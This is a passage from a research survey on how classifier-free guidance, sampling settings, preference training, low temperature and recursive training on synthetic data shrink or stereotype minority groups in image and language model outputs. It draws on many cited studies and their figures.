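StayFair changes the blank prompt, because classifier-free guidance has no classifier to retrain. A text encoder turns each prompt into a list of numbers, and StayFair shifts the blank prompt's numbers along the line between those for, say, "female" and "male". Guidance subtracts the blank-prompt score, so shifting the blank prompt towards "male" pushes the output towards women, and vice versa. The right size of shift differs between prompts, and the researchers chose it by testing several values for the one that kept group shares most stable.

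The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest shares of women across the guidance scales tested. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs. FLUX.2 and Stable Diffusion 3 are text-to-image models, and their figures are averages over prompts for 33 occupations.

| Images | Scales | Standard guidance | With StayFair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smiling | 0–13 | 20.6 | 3.5 |
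| CelebA, blond hair | 0–13 | 39.2 | 12.4 |
| FLUX.2, occupations | 1–5 | 15.9 | 8.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, occupations | 1.5–7.5 | 9.9 | 7.8 |

The correction works much better with an explicit classifier than with a shifted blank prompt. Part of the remaining difference in the last two rows may be sampling noise. Each share comes from about 100 images per random seed, so the highest of five estimates will exceed the lowest even if the true share is constant. Measures of image quality changed little.

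StayFair makes group shares more stable across guidance scales but leaves the model's bias in place, so the shares can still be very unequal. In the Stable Diffusion 3 test, the average distance from an even split of men and women fell only from 38.8 to 34.4 points. Correcting the model alone can leave shares that change with the guidance scale. Kim and colleagues tested two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that earlier methods had debiased at a scale of 7.5, and their shares of women still varied by 13.2 and 19.3 points across scales. StayFair reduced these ranges to 7.6 and 9.4 points.

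Searching for the right shift takes many trial images. A version that needs fewer images generates ten for a new prompt and looks up a suitable value in a table built from other prompts. On Stable Diffusion 3, it reduced the range from 9.9 to 8.6 points, a little over half of the improvement from the full search.

### Why guidance often favours men

Kim and colleagues also compared low and high guidance scales for 25 occupations, each with four wordings of the prompt. They used US workforce statistics to determine which gender was in the majority in each occupation. In FLUX.2, higher guidance increased the majority's share for 96.2 per cent of the prompts about mostly male occupations, but for only 39.6 per cent of those about mostly female ones. Where the majority's share increased, the average increase was 18.2 points for the male occupations and 13.1 for the female ones.

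In Stable Diffusion 3 the corresponding frequencies were 75.0 and 70.8 per cent, a difference of only about two prompts. The difference in size was clearer in that model, at 8.4 points against 5.2.

They attribute this to the blank prompt, which leans female in both models. Guidance moves images away from the blank prompt's output, and so towards men. As in the worked example, whether a group grows depends on how its share under the prompt compares with its share without one. Guidance tended to increase the share of women only if they already made up more than about 63 per cent of the images at the lowest scale in FLUX.2, or 61 per cent in Stable Diffusion 3. An occupation shown as 55 per cent female at that scale would therefore tend to become more male as guidance increases.

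An intervention supports this account. When the researchers shifted the blank prompt towards men, the thresholds fell to 50 per cent in FLUX.2 and 52 per cent in Stable Diffusion 3. The difference in amplification between the two sides of the threshold shrank from 8.2 to 4.7 points in FLUX.2 and from 3.8 to 0.3 points in Stable Diffusion 3, so the blank prompt seems to account for under half of the difference in FLUX.2 and nearly all of it in Stable Diffusion 3. Neither model's training data is public, so it is unknown why the blank prompt leans female. Developers may have rebalanced the data to include more women, in which case the rebalancing had the opposite of its intended effect at the guidance scales people normally use.

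Guidance can severely shrink minority groups, but it does not do so for every prompt, and its effect is less regular when there are more than two groups. Across four racial categories in Stable Diffusion 3, guidance sometimes increased the largest group's share and sometimes reduced it, and the group that lost the most was not always the smallest. For some occupations, guidance also moved the share of women closer to half.

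### Step counts and added noise

In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) varied the sampler settings without changing the trained models. The training data contained a deliberate association, such as digits that usually have a particular background colour, and they measured the proportion of generated images that followed it. This proportion rose with the guidance scale. It was lower than in the training data at low scales with few steps, which means the sampler reduced the bias, and higher than in the training data at high scales.

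One of their tests had the opposite result. In a dataset of the ten digits, 90% of the images of the digit 9 had a grey background, and strong guidance made this majority disappear from the samples. Guidance pushes images away from the average of the whole dataset, and grey is close to that average because it is in the middle of the colour range.

The number of denoising steps also affected group shares. For the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", the share of men in Stable Diffusion 2.1's output rose from 94.9 to 98.7 per cent as the number of steps increased, so the share of women fell by about three quarters, from 5.1 to 1.3 per cent. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because each setting had at least 673 usable images, which gives a margin of error of roughly one percentage point. Image quality stopped improving well before the share of men stopped rising. A developer could therefore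 have used fewer steps and generated more images of women with little or no loss of quality, without any of the special samplers that seek out rare images.

In the smaller models, the step count affected bias only when the sampler added fresh noise during generation, and adding more noise strengthened the bias. Roos and colleagues suggest that each addition of noise gives an image a chance to switch groups, and that switches towards the common group are more likely. They did not test this explanation directly, and it cannot account for the lawyer result, which came from a sampler that adds no noise. For that result, they suspect that taking only a few steps causes numerical errors, which happen to push some images towards rarer outcomes.

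In the coloured digits, noise affected the result only when added at intermediate noise levels. At the highest levels the image had no colour yet, and at the lowest its colour was already settled. This fits the earlier finding that a diffusion model sets the proportions of its modes while they still overlap.

The study's baseline for BFFHQ, a set of face photographs in which most young people are women and most old people are men, is uncertain. The paper's text and one of its charts give the share of photographs that follow this pattern as 95 per cent, but two other charts give 99.5 per cent. The experiments may have used two versions of the data. If 97 per cent of a model's output followed the pattern, the model would have amplified the bias relative to the first figure and reduced it relative to the second. The share rises with the guidance scale under either baseline, but whether a particular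 setting amplified or reduced the bias depends on which baseline is correct.

### Mismatched captions and prompts

*The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* measured how much the mismatch between captions and prompts makes bias amplification look larger than it is. It first compared Stable Diffusion 1.4's images of 62 occupations with all training images whose captions named the same occupation. On average, the generated images were 12.57 percentage points further from an even gender split.

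Much of this gap arose because people tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions stated the gender of 68 per cent of the female mechanics in the training data, but only 30 per cent of the male ones. A prompt such as "A photo of the face of a mechanic" resembles the captions that leave gender out, and the images with those captions are more heavily male. Women appeared in 25 per cent of all training images of engineers, but in only 10 per cent of those whose captions did not mention gender. Women also made up 10 per cent of the engineers the model generated.

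| Comparison | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| All captions naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 |
| The same, only captions without gender words | 2.05 |

Matching the captions to the prompts removed about two-thirds of the apparent amplification. The remaining 4.35 points varied with the prompt wording, from 1.11 for "A photo of the face of" to 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". Using the training captions as prompts removed almost all of the amplification, though what remained after each of these two changes was still statistically distinguishable from zero. The training-caption test is also easy, because real captions are longer than the prompts most people write. They describe clothes, places and activities,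 and often state the gender outright, which leaves little for the model to fill in.

The objection is strong against studies that compare generated images with training data. It is much weaker against the results on guidance and step counts, because those compare images from the same model and prompt under different settings. The share of women among generated lawyers fell when only the number of steps changed, so differences in wording cannot explain the drop.

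## How preference training and low temperature narrow what language models say

Lowering a language model's sampling temperature makes its output more typical and less varied, much as raising the guidance scale does for image models. Developers usually narrow the output in a similar way earlier, when they train the model on people's preferences.

### Temperature

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, z. The sampler converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token:

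p(token i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At a temperature (T) of 1, the sampler uses the probabilities that the model learned. At any other temperature, the sampler raises those probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to one. If one answer has a probability of 90 per cent and another has 10 per cent, a temperature of 0.5 squares both. This gives 0.81 and 0.01, or about 98.8 and 1.2 per cent after rescaling. As T approaches zero, the sampler always picks the most likely token.

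A temperature above 1 makes both rare answers and nonsensical tokens more common. Suppose 50,000 nonsensical tokens share a probability of 0.1 per cent, and the two answers share the rest. At T = 1.4, the minority answer rises from 10 to about 15 per cent, while the nonsensical tokens rise to a total of about 12 per cent. At that rate, a paragraph of a hundred tokens would almost certainly contain some nonsense.

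### Training on preferences

Developers start from a base model, which has learned to predict a large body of text. They usually fine-tune it on example conversations, and then on comparisons in which raters choose the better of two responses. In a common version of this last stage, a separate reward model learns from the comparisons to give each response y a reward, r(y). Training then looks for the distribution π that maximises

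E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

Here π_ref is the model before this stage, and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. The optimum is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

If every response had the same reward, the model would not change. Otherwise, a small penalty weight β turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. The penalty does little to protect rare responses because it is a reverse KL divergence, which averages over the trained model's output. Removing a response that had a probability of 10 per cent adds only −β log 0.9, or about 0.105β, to the penalty.

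A modest majority preference can therefore dominate a model's responses. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn choices into rewards, sets the reward gap between two responses to the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. If 60 per cent of raters prefer the first, the gap is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. If the two responses began equally likely, their probabilities after training would be 60 and 40 per cent with β = 1. With β = 0.1, the response that 40 per cent of raters preferred would fall to about 1.7 per cent, and the other would rise to about 98.3 per cent.

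### The preference for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters' tastes lean in a predictable direction, towards text that is familiar and easy to process. They call this typicality bias and write the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

where r_true is the response's actual usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. (The full version has a noise term, which cancels.) The base model's log-probability serves as the measure of familiarity. Substituting this reward into the optimum gives

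π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(y)/β)

Among equally useful responses, only the first factor matters, so any positive α raises the base probabilities to a power above 1. When α equals β, the exponent is 2, and a 90/10 split becomes about 98.8/1.2, just as it does at a temperature of 0.5. The exponents multiply, so if the answers are single tokens and a user samples this trained model at T = 0.5, the total exponent is 4 and the minority answer appears about once in 6,600 attempts.

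Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias on 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a set of human ratings. The responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 using one base model's probabilities and 0.65 using another's. A response that was one standard deviation more typical had 42 to 47 per cent higher odds of being rated more helpful.

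This is good evidence that α is positive, though familiar text may also be clearer and therefore more useful. The estimates do not give the size of the exponent, because they use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. In four other preference datasets, the preferred response was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. Those comparisons did not control for correctness, and in one dataset the ratings came from GPT-4 instead of people.

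Typicality bias is also only part of the reason trained models lack variety. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model with public versions from each stage of training. Their score is 100 per cent minus the average similarity between responses. It was 45.4 per cent for the base model, 20.8 per cent after fine-tuning on example conversations, and 10.8 per cent after preference training. About 70 per cent of the loss therefore occurred before preference training began.

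Fine-tuning on examples doesn't always have this effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that it could bring variety closer to the target by raising or lowering it, depending on the model and dataset. The format of the conversation may also contribute to the narrowing. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that the markers that structure a chat narrow the output considerably, and that the narrowing persists at high temperatures.

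### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which changes only the prompt. For example, the user asks for five jokes with a probability for each, instead of one joke. A narrowed model still gives its most likely response, but that response is now a list, which can reflect the range of the base model's responses.

With this method, the preference-trained version of Tulu 3 kept 66.8 per cent of the base model's variety, compared with 23.8 per cent for direct requests. Across several commercial and open models, the method made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied, with larger gains in more capable models. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

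| Request | Jokes | Poems | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1.83 | 1.90 | 2.74 |
| List of answers | 2.93 | 2.07 | 2.76 |
| List with probabilities | 3.01 | 2.39 | 3.06 |

For jokes, a plain list achieved nearly all of the improvement. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found little benefit from adding probabilities. In tests requesting up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 92.8 per cent of the possible answers with a plain request for all of them and 87.2 per cent with verbalized sampling. A small Llama model covered 92.4 per cent with the plain request and 93.8 per cent with verbalized sampling. *Sample What You Say* (2026) found that, in a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, verbalized sampling reduced the error in sampling from a stated distribution by at most 12 per cent, and raising the temperature reduced it by less than 10 per cent.

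*BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most general-purpose models came closer to human response distributions when they stated the distribution than when researchers sampled answers one at a time. But this method recovers the distribution of text, which may differ from that of people. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed US states with probabilities, the probabilities closely matched how often each state appeared in a large collection of web text. A group that rarely appears in web text would therefore remain rare in the model's answers.

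### Language models as survey respondents

Researchers and companies increasingly use language models in place of human survey participants, usually by instructing the model to answer as a person of a given age, gender or ethnicity. Models can misrepresent a minority in two ways. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a review of research on output diversity, distinguishes erasure, in which open-ended prompts produce mostly majority identities, from stereotyping, in which a group appears only in a narrow form. Either could reduce the number of distinct answers, as could a loss of variety within the majority. Finding out how a minority is affected therefore requires comparing its simulated members with its real ones.

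*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024; later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*) compared answers from people and language models. The study recruited 3,200 people in the United States and covered 16 identities based on race, gender, combinations of the two, age and disability. Participants wrote free-text answers about their own group's experience, political issues and other topics, and some answered as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models from 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored) each wrote 100 answers per identity and question.

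The models often sounded more like outsiders imitating a group than like its members. Four models and six measures of similarity gave 24 comparisons per group on the question of what it is like to belong to that group. The answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' version in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for white people, so the problem is not confined to minorities. On political questions, with 48 comparisons per group, the counts were 27 for people with impaired vision, 32 for non-binary people and 15 for white people. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, its answer focused on being unable to see images of crowds at the border. The effect did not appear in more constrained tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive.

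The answers were also less varied than people's for nearly every identity, model and measure. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of five answer categories in 100 attempts. When answering as non-binary people, the models often wrote about the difficulty of having their pronouns ignored, while real participants described using different pronouns and disagreements over who counts as non-binary. Raising GPT-4's temperature to 1.4 made its wording as varied as people's, but only because the text had become incoherent, and its answers still varied less in meaning.

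Likelihood training does not fully explain this flattening. Wang and colleagues attribute the flattening to it, arguing that it rewards the most probable answer, but a model maximises likelihood by matching the whole distribution, including its rare answers. Preference training cannot be the full explanation either, because Wizard Vicuna Uncensored was also flattened, even though its fine-tuning data left out alignment-related answers.

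Almost every group lost variety, so the study does not establish that minorities lose more. Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, provide more direct evidence of a difference between groups. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) describes this difference as particularly marked across racial groups. But to prove that a model compresses one group more than another, researchers also need to know how varied each group really is. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review, says only that variance is "potentially" lower for historically disadvantaged groups and others with little presence online. *Population Fidelity* (2026) cites evidence that which groups are misrepresented varies arbitrarily between models and topics.

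### Results from newer models

Studies from 2026 confirm the overall loss of variety. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), simulated respondents varied less than people on all 27 questions and had about 24 per cent of the human variance. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) found that the typical ratio of simulated to human standard deviation was 0.49, 0.63 and 0.58 in three datasets, but 0.99 in a fourth, which contributed only four questions.

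Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested how Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models reproduced variation between and within groups, using data on US attitudes and on values in 63 countries. Political views explained about 1.5 per cent of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to about 67 per cent among simulated ones.

Chen and colleagues call this the opposite of flattening, because the models exaggerate differences between groups. But it also suggests that the models lose variation within groups. If political views explain 67 per cent of the variation, only 33 per cent remains among people who share those views, compared with 98.5 per cent in reality. Unless the simulated population varies more overall than the real one, the average variance within political groups is at most about a third of its real value.

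Verbalized sampling, which asks the model for a probability for each answer, brought the overall results closer to the human ones but left the groups stereotyped. On the US questions, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between simulated and human answers fell from 0.056–0.090 to 0.011–0.023. But for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the typical excess in the share of variation explained by group membership rose from 8.1 to 10.4 percentage points.

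Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compared real and simulated respondents' complete sets of answers to 100 questions. They measured the distance from the worst-matched real respondents to their nearest simulated ones, then divided it by the corresponding distance between real respondents. A score of 1 means the simulation represents people as well as another human sample would.

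| Source of respondents | World Values Survey | US election survey |
|---|---|---|
| Another human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical model with correlations | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn independently | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| The same, with answer shares corrected | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |

The two statistical methods had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to the same people whose answers they were meant to match. Still, the language models did worse than even a method that ignores all connections between answers. Three of the six models gave answers that clustered around those of typical respondents. On the US election survey, the other three tended to produce combinations of answers unlike those of any real person. Changing the temperature from 0.1 to 1.5 changed a model's score by at most 0.033. The more capable GPT-5.4 and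 Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly scored better than smaller models from the same families, but their answers clustered more around those of typical respondents.

### Richer prompts, interviews and fine-tuning

Testing simulated respondents with only a short demographic description may understate how much of the missing variation they can recover, since more information about each person helps. When Kumagae and Kaneko included all of a respondent's earlier answers in the prompt instead of up to three, the score improved in all twelve combinations of model and survey. However, it became significantly better than independent draws in only two, and never beat the statistical model with correlations.

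Adding invented detail to personas can reduce real differences between countries. In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) used four open models to simulate people from several countries. When prompts specified only a country, the models exaggerated the differences between countries to between 184 and 501 per cent of their real size. Detailed personas usually matched each country's answers better, but they reduced the differences to between 14 and 59 per cent of their real size. This may be partly because the personas' attributes, such as personality and beliefs, were drawn from the same list for every country. The result doesn't show whether the personas restored variety within each country.

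Basing simulated respondents on interviews with real people is the most promising option. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) cites a study whose simulated respondents, each based on a two-hour interview, predicted that person's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as people repeat their own. Kumagae and Kaneko point out that the study's researchers acknowledged such simulations could still misrepresent how attitudes correlate across a population. Fine-tuning on survey data also improves accuracy, according to *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), but the same paper cites evidence that neither fine-tuning nor persona prompts reproduce the correlations in the World Values Survey.

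Both approaches get their added variety from real respondents. They could represent a small group better if enough of its members took part, but they are much less useful to a researcher who wanted a simulation because those members were hard to recruit.

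## What happens when models are trained on other models' output

Developers may train a model on another model's output, either because they collected it from the web with other data or because they chose to use synthetic records. The new model then learns from data in which rare groups' share may already have shrunk, and its own output may become training data for a later model.

### Resampling without model error

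Even a perfect learner would lose small groups if each generation saw only a finite sample of the previous generation's output. Suppose a minority group makes up 5 per cent of a population. Each model learns the group's share of its training data exactly and generates 128 records, which replace the old data. The number of minority records in the first sample has a mean of 6.4, and the standard deviation of the group's share is

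√(0.05 × 0.95 / 128) ≈ 0.019

or about 1.9 percentage points. The next model starts from the new share, whatever it happens to be.

The expected share remains 5 per cent in every generation because gains and losses balance on average, but the deviations build up. After six generations the standard deviation is about 4.7 points, and there is a 17 per cent chance that the group has vanished. A share of zero is permanent because a model trained on no minority records can't produce any, and a share of 100 per cent is permanent for the same reason. The process must eventually reach one of these end points. Because the average stays at 5 per cent, the probability of ending at 100 per cent is 0.05 and the probability of ending at zero is 0.95.

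In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) give the general result that a category with an original probability of q eventually disappears with probability 1 − q. They prove a similar result for a bell curve that each generation refits to a fixed number of samples. The variance estimate is right on average at every step, yet the variance shrinks to zero in the long run.

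Larger datasets slow this down. In the example, the expected diversity (the share multiplied by one minus the share) halves in about 88 generations with 128 records and about 693,000 with a million. A larger dataset helps a very small group little, because the group's survival depends more on its number of records than on its percentage. A group with six or seven records among a million has about an 18 per cent chance of vanishing within six generations, almost the same as in the pool of 128.

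### Errors with a direction

Chance can raise or lower a group's share of the data, but model errors often shift it in one direction. If a minority's share of each model's output were nine-tenths of its share of the training data, its expected share would fall from 5 to 2.7 per cent in six generations, however large the dataset.

Selective sampling has a similar effect. Suppose a language model chooses between two one-word answers, one with a probability of 5 per cent, and each generation trains on output sampled at a temperature of 0.9. With unlimited data, the rarer answer would fall to 3.7 per cent after one generation and to 0.4 per cent after six, because each round raises the odds to the power of 1/0.9 and these exponents multiply.

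*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) found that bias amplification depends closely on whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training distribution. Low temperatures, strong guidance and preference training all make outputs less like such samples.

Fitting errors can also compound. In *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion*, a small denoising network lost variance when it learned from data based on handwritten sevens. It lost more when retrained on its own output, and the result had no meaningful structure. In a simpler test, *ForTIFAI* (2025) repeatedly refitted a bell curve. The tails eventually disappeared even with the standard estimates of the mean and variance, and adding noise to those estimates made the tails disappear much faster.

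### Model collapse

Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" for this degeneration across successive models. It differs from mode collapse, which can occur in a single model without retraining. In early model collapse, models lose information about the tails of the distribution. In late model collapse, the output barely resembles the original data and often has much less variance. The researchers attribute the process to finite samples, models too inflexible to represent the data, and training procedures that fail to find the best fit.

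Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter language model, on Wikipedia text. They then trained each successor on its predecessor's continuations of the original text. Performance on real text deteriorated over the generations. By the ninth, a prompt about church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. Later models produced more text to which the original model assigned high probability, but also some that it would almost never have produced. When each generation's training data included a random 10 per cent of the original data, performance declined only slightly.

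The models generated text by beam search, which looks for highly probable sequences, so the experiment combined resampling with selective sampling. It measured average performance, not the representation of any group. Shumailov and colleagues point out that improbable events often matter to marginalised people, but this is an inference from the loss of tails.

### Feedback loops and minority groups

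In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained chains of image generators, each on its predecessor's output, and measured group sizes by using classifiers to label 1,000 images from each generation. On the CelebA photographs, one of the two gender groups fell to zero within ten generations. Both genders are common in CelebA, so even a common group can disappear when the training data is entirely synthetic.

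Other datasets gave different results. On FairFace, which has a more even racial mix of faces, the images deteriorated but the group shares remained balanced. In a set of coloured handwritten digits, where colour represented the group, the images converged on a shape like an 8. Each group lost nearly all its variety, but both colours remained common, so the group shares changed little. The classifiers were trained on undamaged images, so their labels probably became less reliable as the images got worse.

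Wyllie and colleagues also show how a developer could miss the damage. In a related experiment, each classifier learned from labels the previous classifier assigned. Each one appeared almost perfectly accurate and fair when evaluated against its predecessor's labels, even though accuracy and fairness had declined relative to the original data.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) report in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* that a language model can become less fair before its general performance falls. They repeatedly trained a model with half a billion parameters on biographies it had generated, then asked it to identify the occupations in real biographies. Over five rounds, a score for the gap in accuracy between men's and women's biographies rose from 13.18 to 19.38. Meanwhile, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, fell from 16.07 to 10.55.

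The improvement in perplexity is weak evidence that the model otherwise still worked well, because the researchers calculated it on each round's training text, which may have become easier to predict. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 42 to 32 per cent. The first-round results support their claim better, because the gender gap widened to 15.84 while the MMLU score hardly changed. But when the model wrote biographies from a few examples instead of continuing real ones, the gap widened to 18.82 and then returned to 13.45 as general performance fell to the level of guessing. The study measured unequal accuracy, which is at most an indirect sign of lost coverage.

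### A rare group that keeps its share and loses its core

*Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) tracked a rare region and the core within it. Every training pool contained 128 records, and the first pool was entirely real. In each of the next six rounds, the researchers trained a new model from scratch on a fixed number of fresh real records and filled the rest of the pool with the previous model's output. In some runs, they added random noise to the synthetic records before training. A run counted as a failure if the core's share of the final model's output was less than half its share of the real data.

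Their image study used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing and accessories. T-shirts made up 80 per cent of the data and bags 20 per cent. The rare region was every image that a fixed classifier labelled as a bag. The core, about 10 per cent of the data, was the images that the classifier rated at least as bag-like as the median real bag.

In the main experiment, each pool contained 72 fresh images and 56 synthetic ones. The generator produced each synthetic image from a compressed code to which the researchers had added noise. After six rounds, the classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the core had fallen from about 10 per cent of all images to 5.7 per cent, or 57.4 per cent of its reference share.

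The change in any region's share equals the inflow minus the outflow:

change = P(outside before, inside after) − P(inside before, outside after)

Noise pushed T-shirts across the classifier's boundary faster than it pushed bags the other way, so the proportion of synthetic images labelled as bags rose by an average of 2.26 percentage points per round. Counting bags would therefore have hidden the loss from the core, where between 67 and 76 per cent of images left in each round and far fewer entered. The core's share of the synthetic images fell from about 6.5 to 2.8 per cent, or from about 3.6 images to 1.6 in a batch of 56.

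Even without noise, the core fell to 81.9 per cent of its reference share, though more than half of every pool was real data. The table shows how often runs failed and how often Zhang and colleagues had predicted they would.

| Fresh images out of 128 | Noise | Observed failures | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | No | 42.2% | 35.0% |
| 72 | No | 8.9% | 10.9% |
| 72 | Yes | 35.4% | 34.6% |
| 112 | Yes | 7.8% | 10.3% |

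Rarer groups were more vulnerable. In separate runs without noise, bags made up 1.25 to 12.5 per cent of the data, and 16 to 76 of the 128 images were fresh. The failure rate exceeded 20 per cent in 15 of the 16 settings.

The forecasts do not require running every six-round chain. Given a model's output probabilities, the number of rare and core records in the next pool is the sum of three independent random counts, one each for fresh records, unaltered synthetic records and noisy synthetic records. The researchers trained many single-generation models on pools with different counts to measure how a model's output depends on them. They combined these two steps mathematically over six rounds and fixed the forecasts before running the chains used to check them.

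The forecast's average error was 3.14 percentage points for the four settings in the table. A simpler forecast, which assumed that each model copies the proportions in its training data, was off by 10.78 points. In tests on two-dimensional data, nine of ten types of model had average errors between 2.60 and 5.69 points. The tenth, a standard DDIM diffusion sampler, had an error of 16.38 points because its output drifted further from the data every round, so results from one generation poorly predicted results after six.

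In the two-dimensional tests, the damage also depended on how the noise was distributed across records, not just on its total amount. With a 5 per cent group and 40 fresh records, a diffusion model failed in 26 per cent of runs when every synthetic record received moderate noise, and in 52 per cent when a quarter of them received stronger noise with the same overall variance. When the groups were twice as far apart, most models failed almost every time with either method. Two types of model failed less often, and for these, noise on every record did more harm.

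Even the core measure can be misleading. With moderate noise on every synthetic record, only 2.5 per cent of runs failed when the rare group made up 0.625 per cent of the data, far fewer than when it made up 5 per cent. This is probably because displaced majority cases sometimes landed in the core, and a few were enough to make up the small share expected there.

These results show a mechanism but are not a forecast for commercial models. Pools of 128 records exaggerate chance effects, the images were simple, and the noise was added deliberately. The noisy image experiment covered only one pair of classes, one group size and one noise level. A core defined by a classifier's confidence may differ from what a person would consider typical.

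### Whether real data prevents the loss

The main reply to warnings about model collapse is that developers do not normally delete all their old data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that error on test data stayed bounded when synthetic data was added to the original real data instead of replacing it. *Collapse or Thrive* (2025) compared replacement with accumulation for bell curves, kernel density estimates (smooth curves fitted to data points) and fine-tuned language models, and found that replacement caused collapse in all three. Other theoretical work, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, identifies conditions under which a large enough share of fresh real data keeps repeated training stable.

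This is strong evidence against the most severe predictions, but most of it concerns average quality. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists several meanings of "model collapse", including any increase in average error and the loss of rare data, which it calls "coverage collapse". Preventing one does not necessarily prevent the other. Dropping a small group entirely raises the likelihood loss far more than shrinking it does. If test error is stable, the complete loss of a distinct group is therefore unlikely, but compression could easily go undetected.

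The accumulation experiments in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* also used random samples from the previous model as training data. The paper leaves human filtering and deterministic generation for future work, although either could push the drift in a consistent direction.

Simple arithmetic suggests that keeping earlier records as new ones are added protects small groups well against loss by chance. In the resampling example, if each generation added 128 records and deleted none, the standard deviation of the minority's share would never exceed about 2.5 percentage points, and any real minority records would stay in the pool. If each generation instead replaced the pool but included 40 fresh records, the limit would be about 2.6 points.

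Protection is weaker against errors that consistently go in one direction. The next table shows the minority's expected share of the training data if the group's share of each model's output is nine-tenths of its share of that model's training data.

| Training data in each generation | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Only the latest synthetic data | 1.7% | Below 0.001% |
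| Latest synthetic data, 10% fresh | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| Latest synthetic data, 31% fresh | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| All real and synthetic data so far | 4.1% | 3.3% |

A constant supply of fresh data stops the decline, but at a level below the original 5 per cent. Accumulating data without a fresh supply only slows the decline, because real records make up a shrinking share of the pool.

*The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026), a position paper, accepts that runaway error often comes from replacing all the data with model output, which is unrealistic. It argues that subtler losses still threaten speakers of languages with little text online, whose data is already in the tails of the distribution. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) describes accumulating data as stable in the long run, but notes that the tails often erode before a general collapse. Neither point establishes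 how much real models trained on web data have lost.

Fresh data helps a group only if it includes that group. A random batch of 40 real records has a 13 per cent chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population, and a 67 per cent chance if the group makes up 1 per cent. People may also stop contributing data to a system that serves them badly. Wyllie and colleagues simulated this by letting a classifier's errors determine which real images remained available. An even mix of real and synthetic data greatly slowed the collapse, but the real data also became less representative.

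## Unequal errors across groups in synthetic tables, and what privacy noise adds

Fresh real data slows the loss of rare cases, but people who work with synthetic tables often have no real data. Laws and internal rules frequently stop hospitals, banks and statistics agencies from sharing individual records, so some train a generator on the records and release its output instead. *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects* (Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro, 2021) lists the US Census Bureau, England's National Health Service and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) among the bodies that have promoted such releases. *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin, 2026) points out that outside analysts typically see only the synthetic version. These analysts have little chance of noticing if the table misrepresents a small group.

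### Measuring unequal losses

Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, ask whether synthetic data loses the same amount of usefulness for every group. Usefulness, U, can be any measure that suits the purpose, such as the accuracy of a classifier when it is tested on real members of group k. The group's loss is then

loss(k) = U(real data, k) − U(synthetic data, k)

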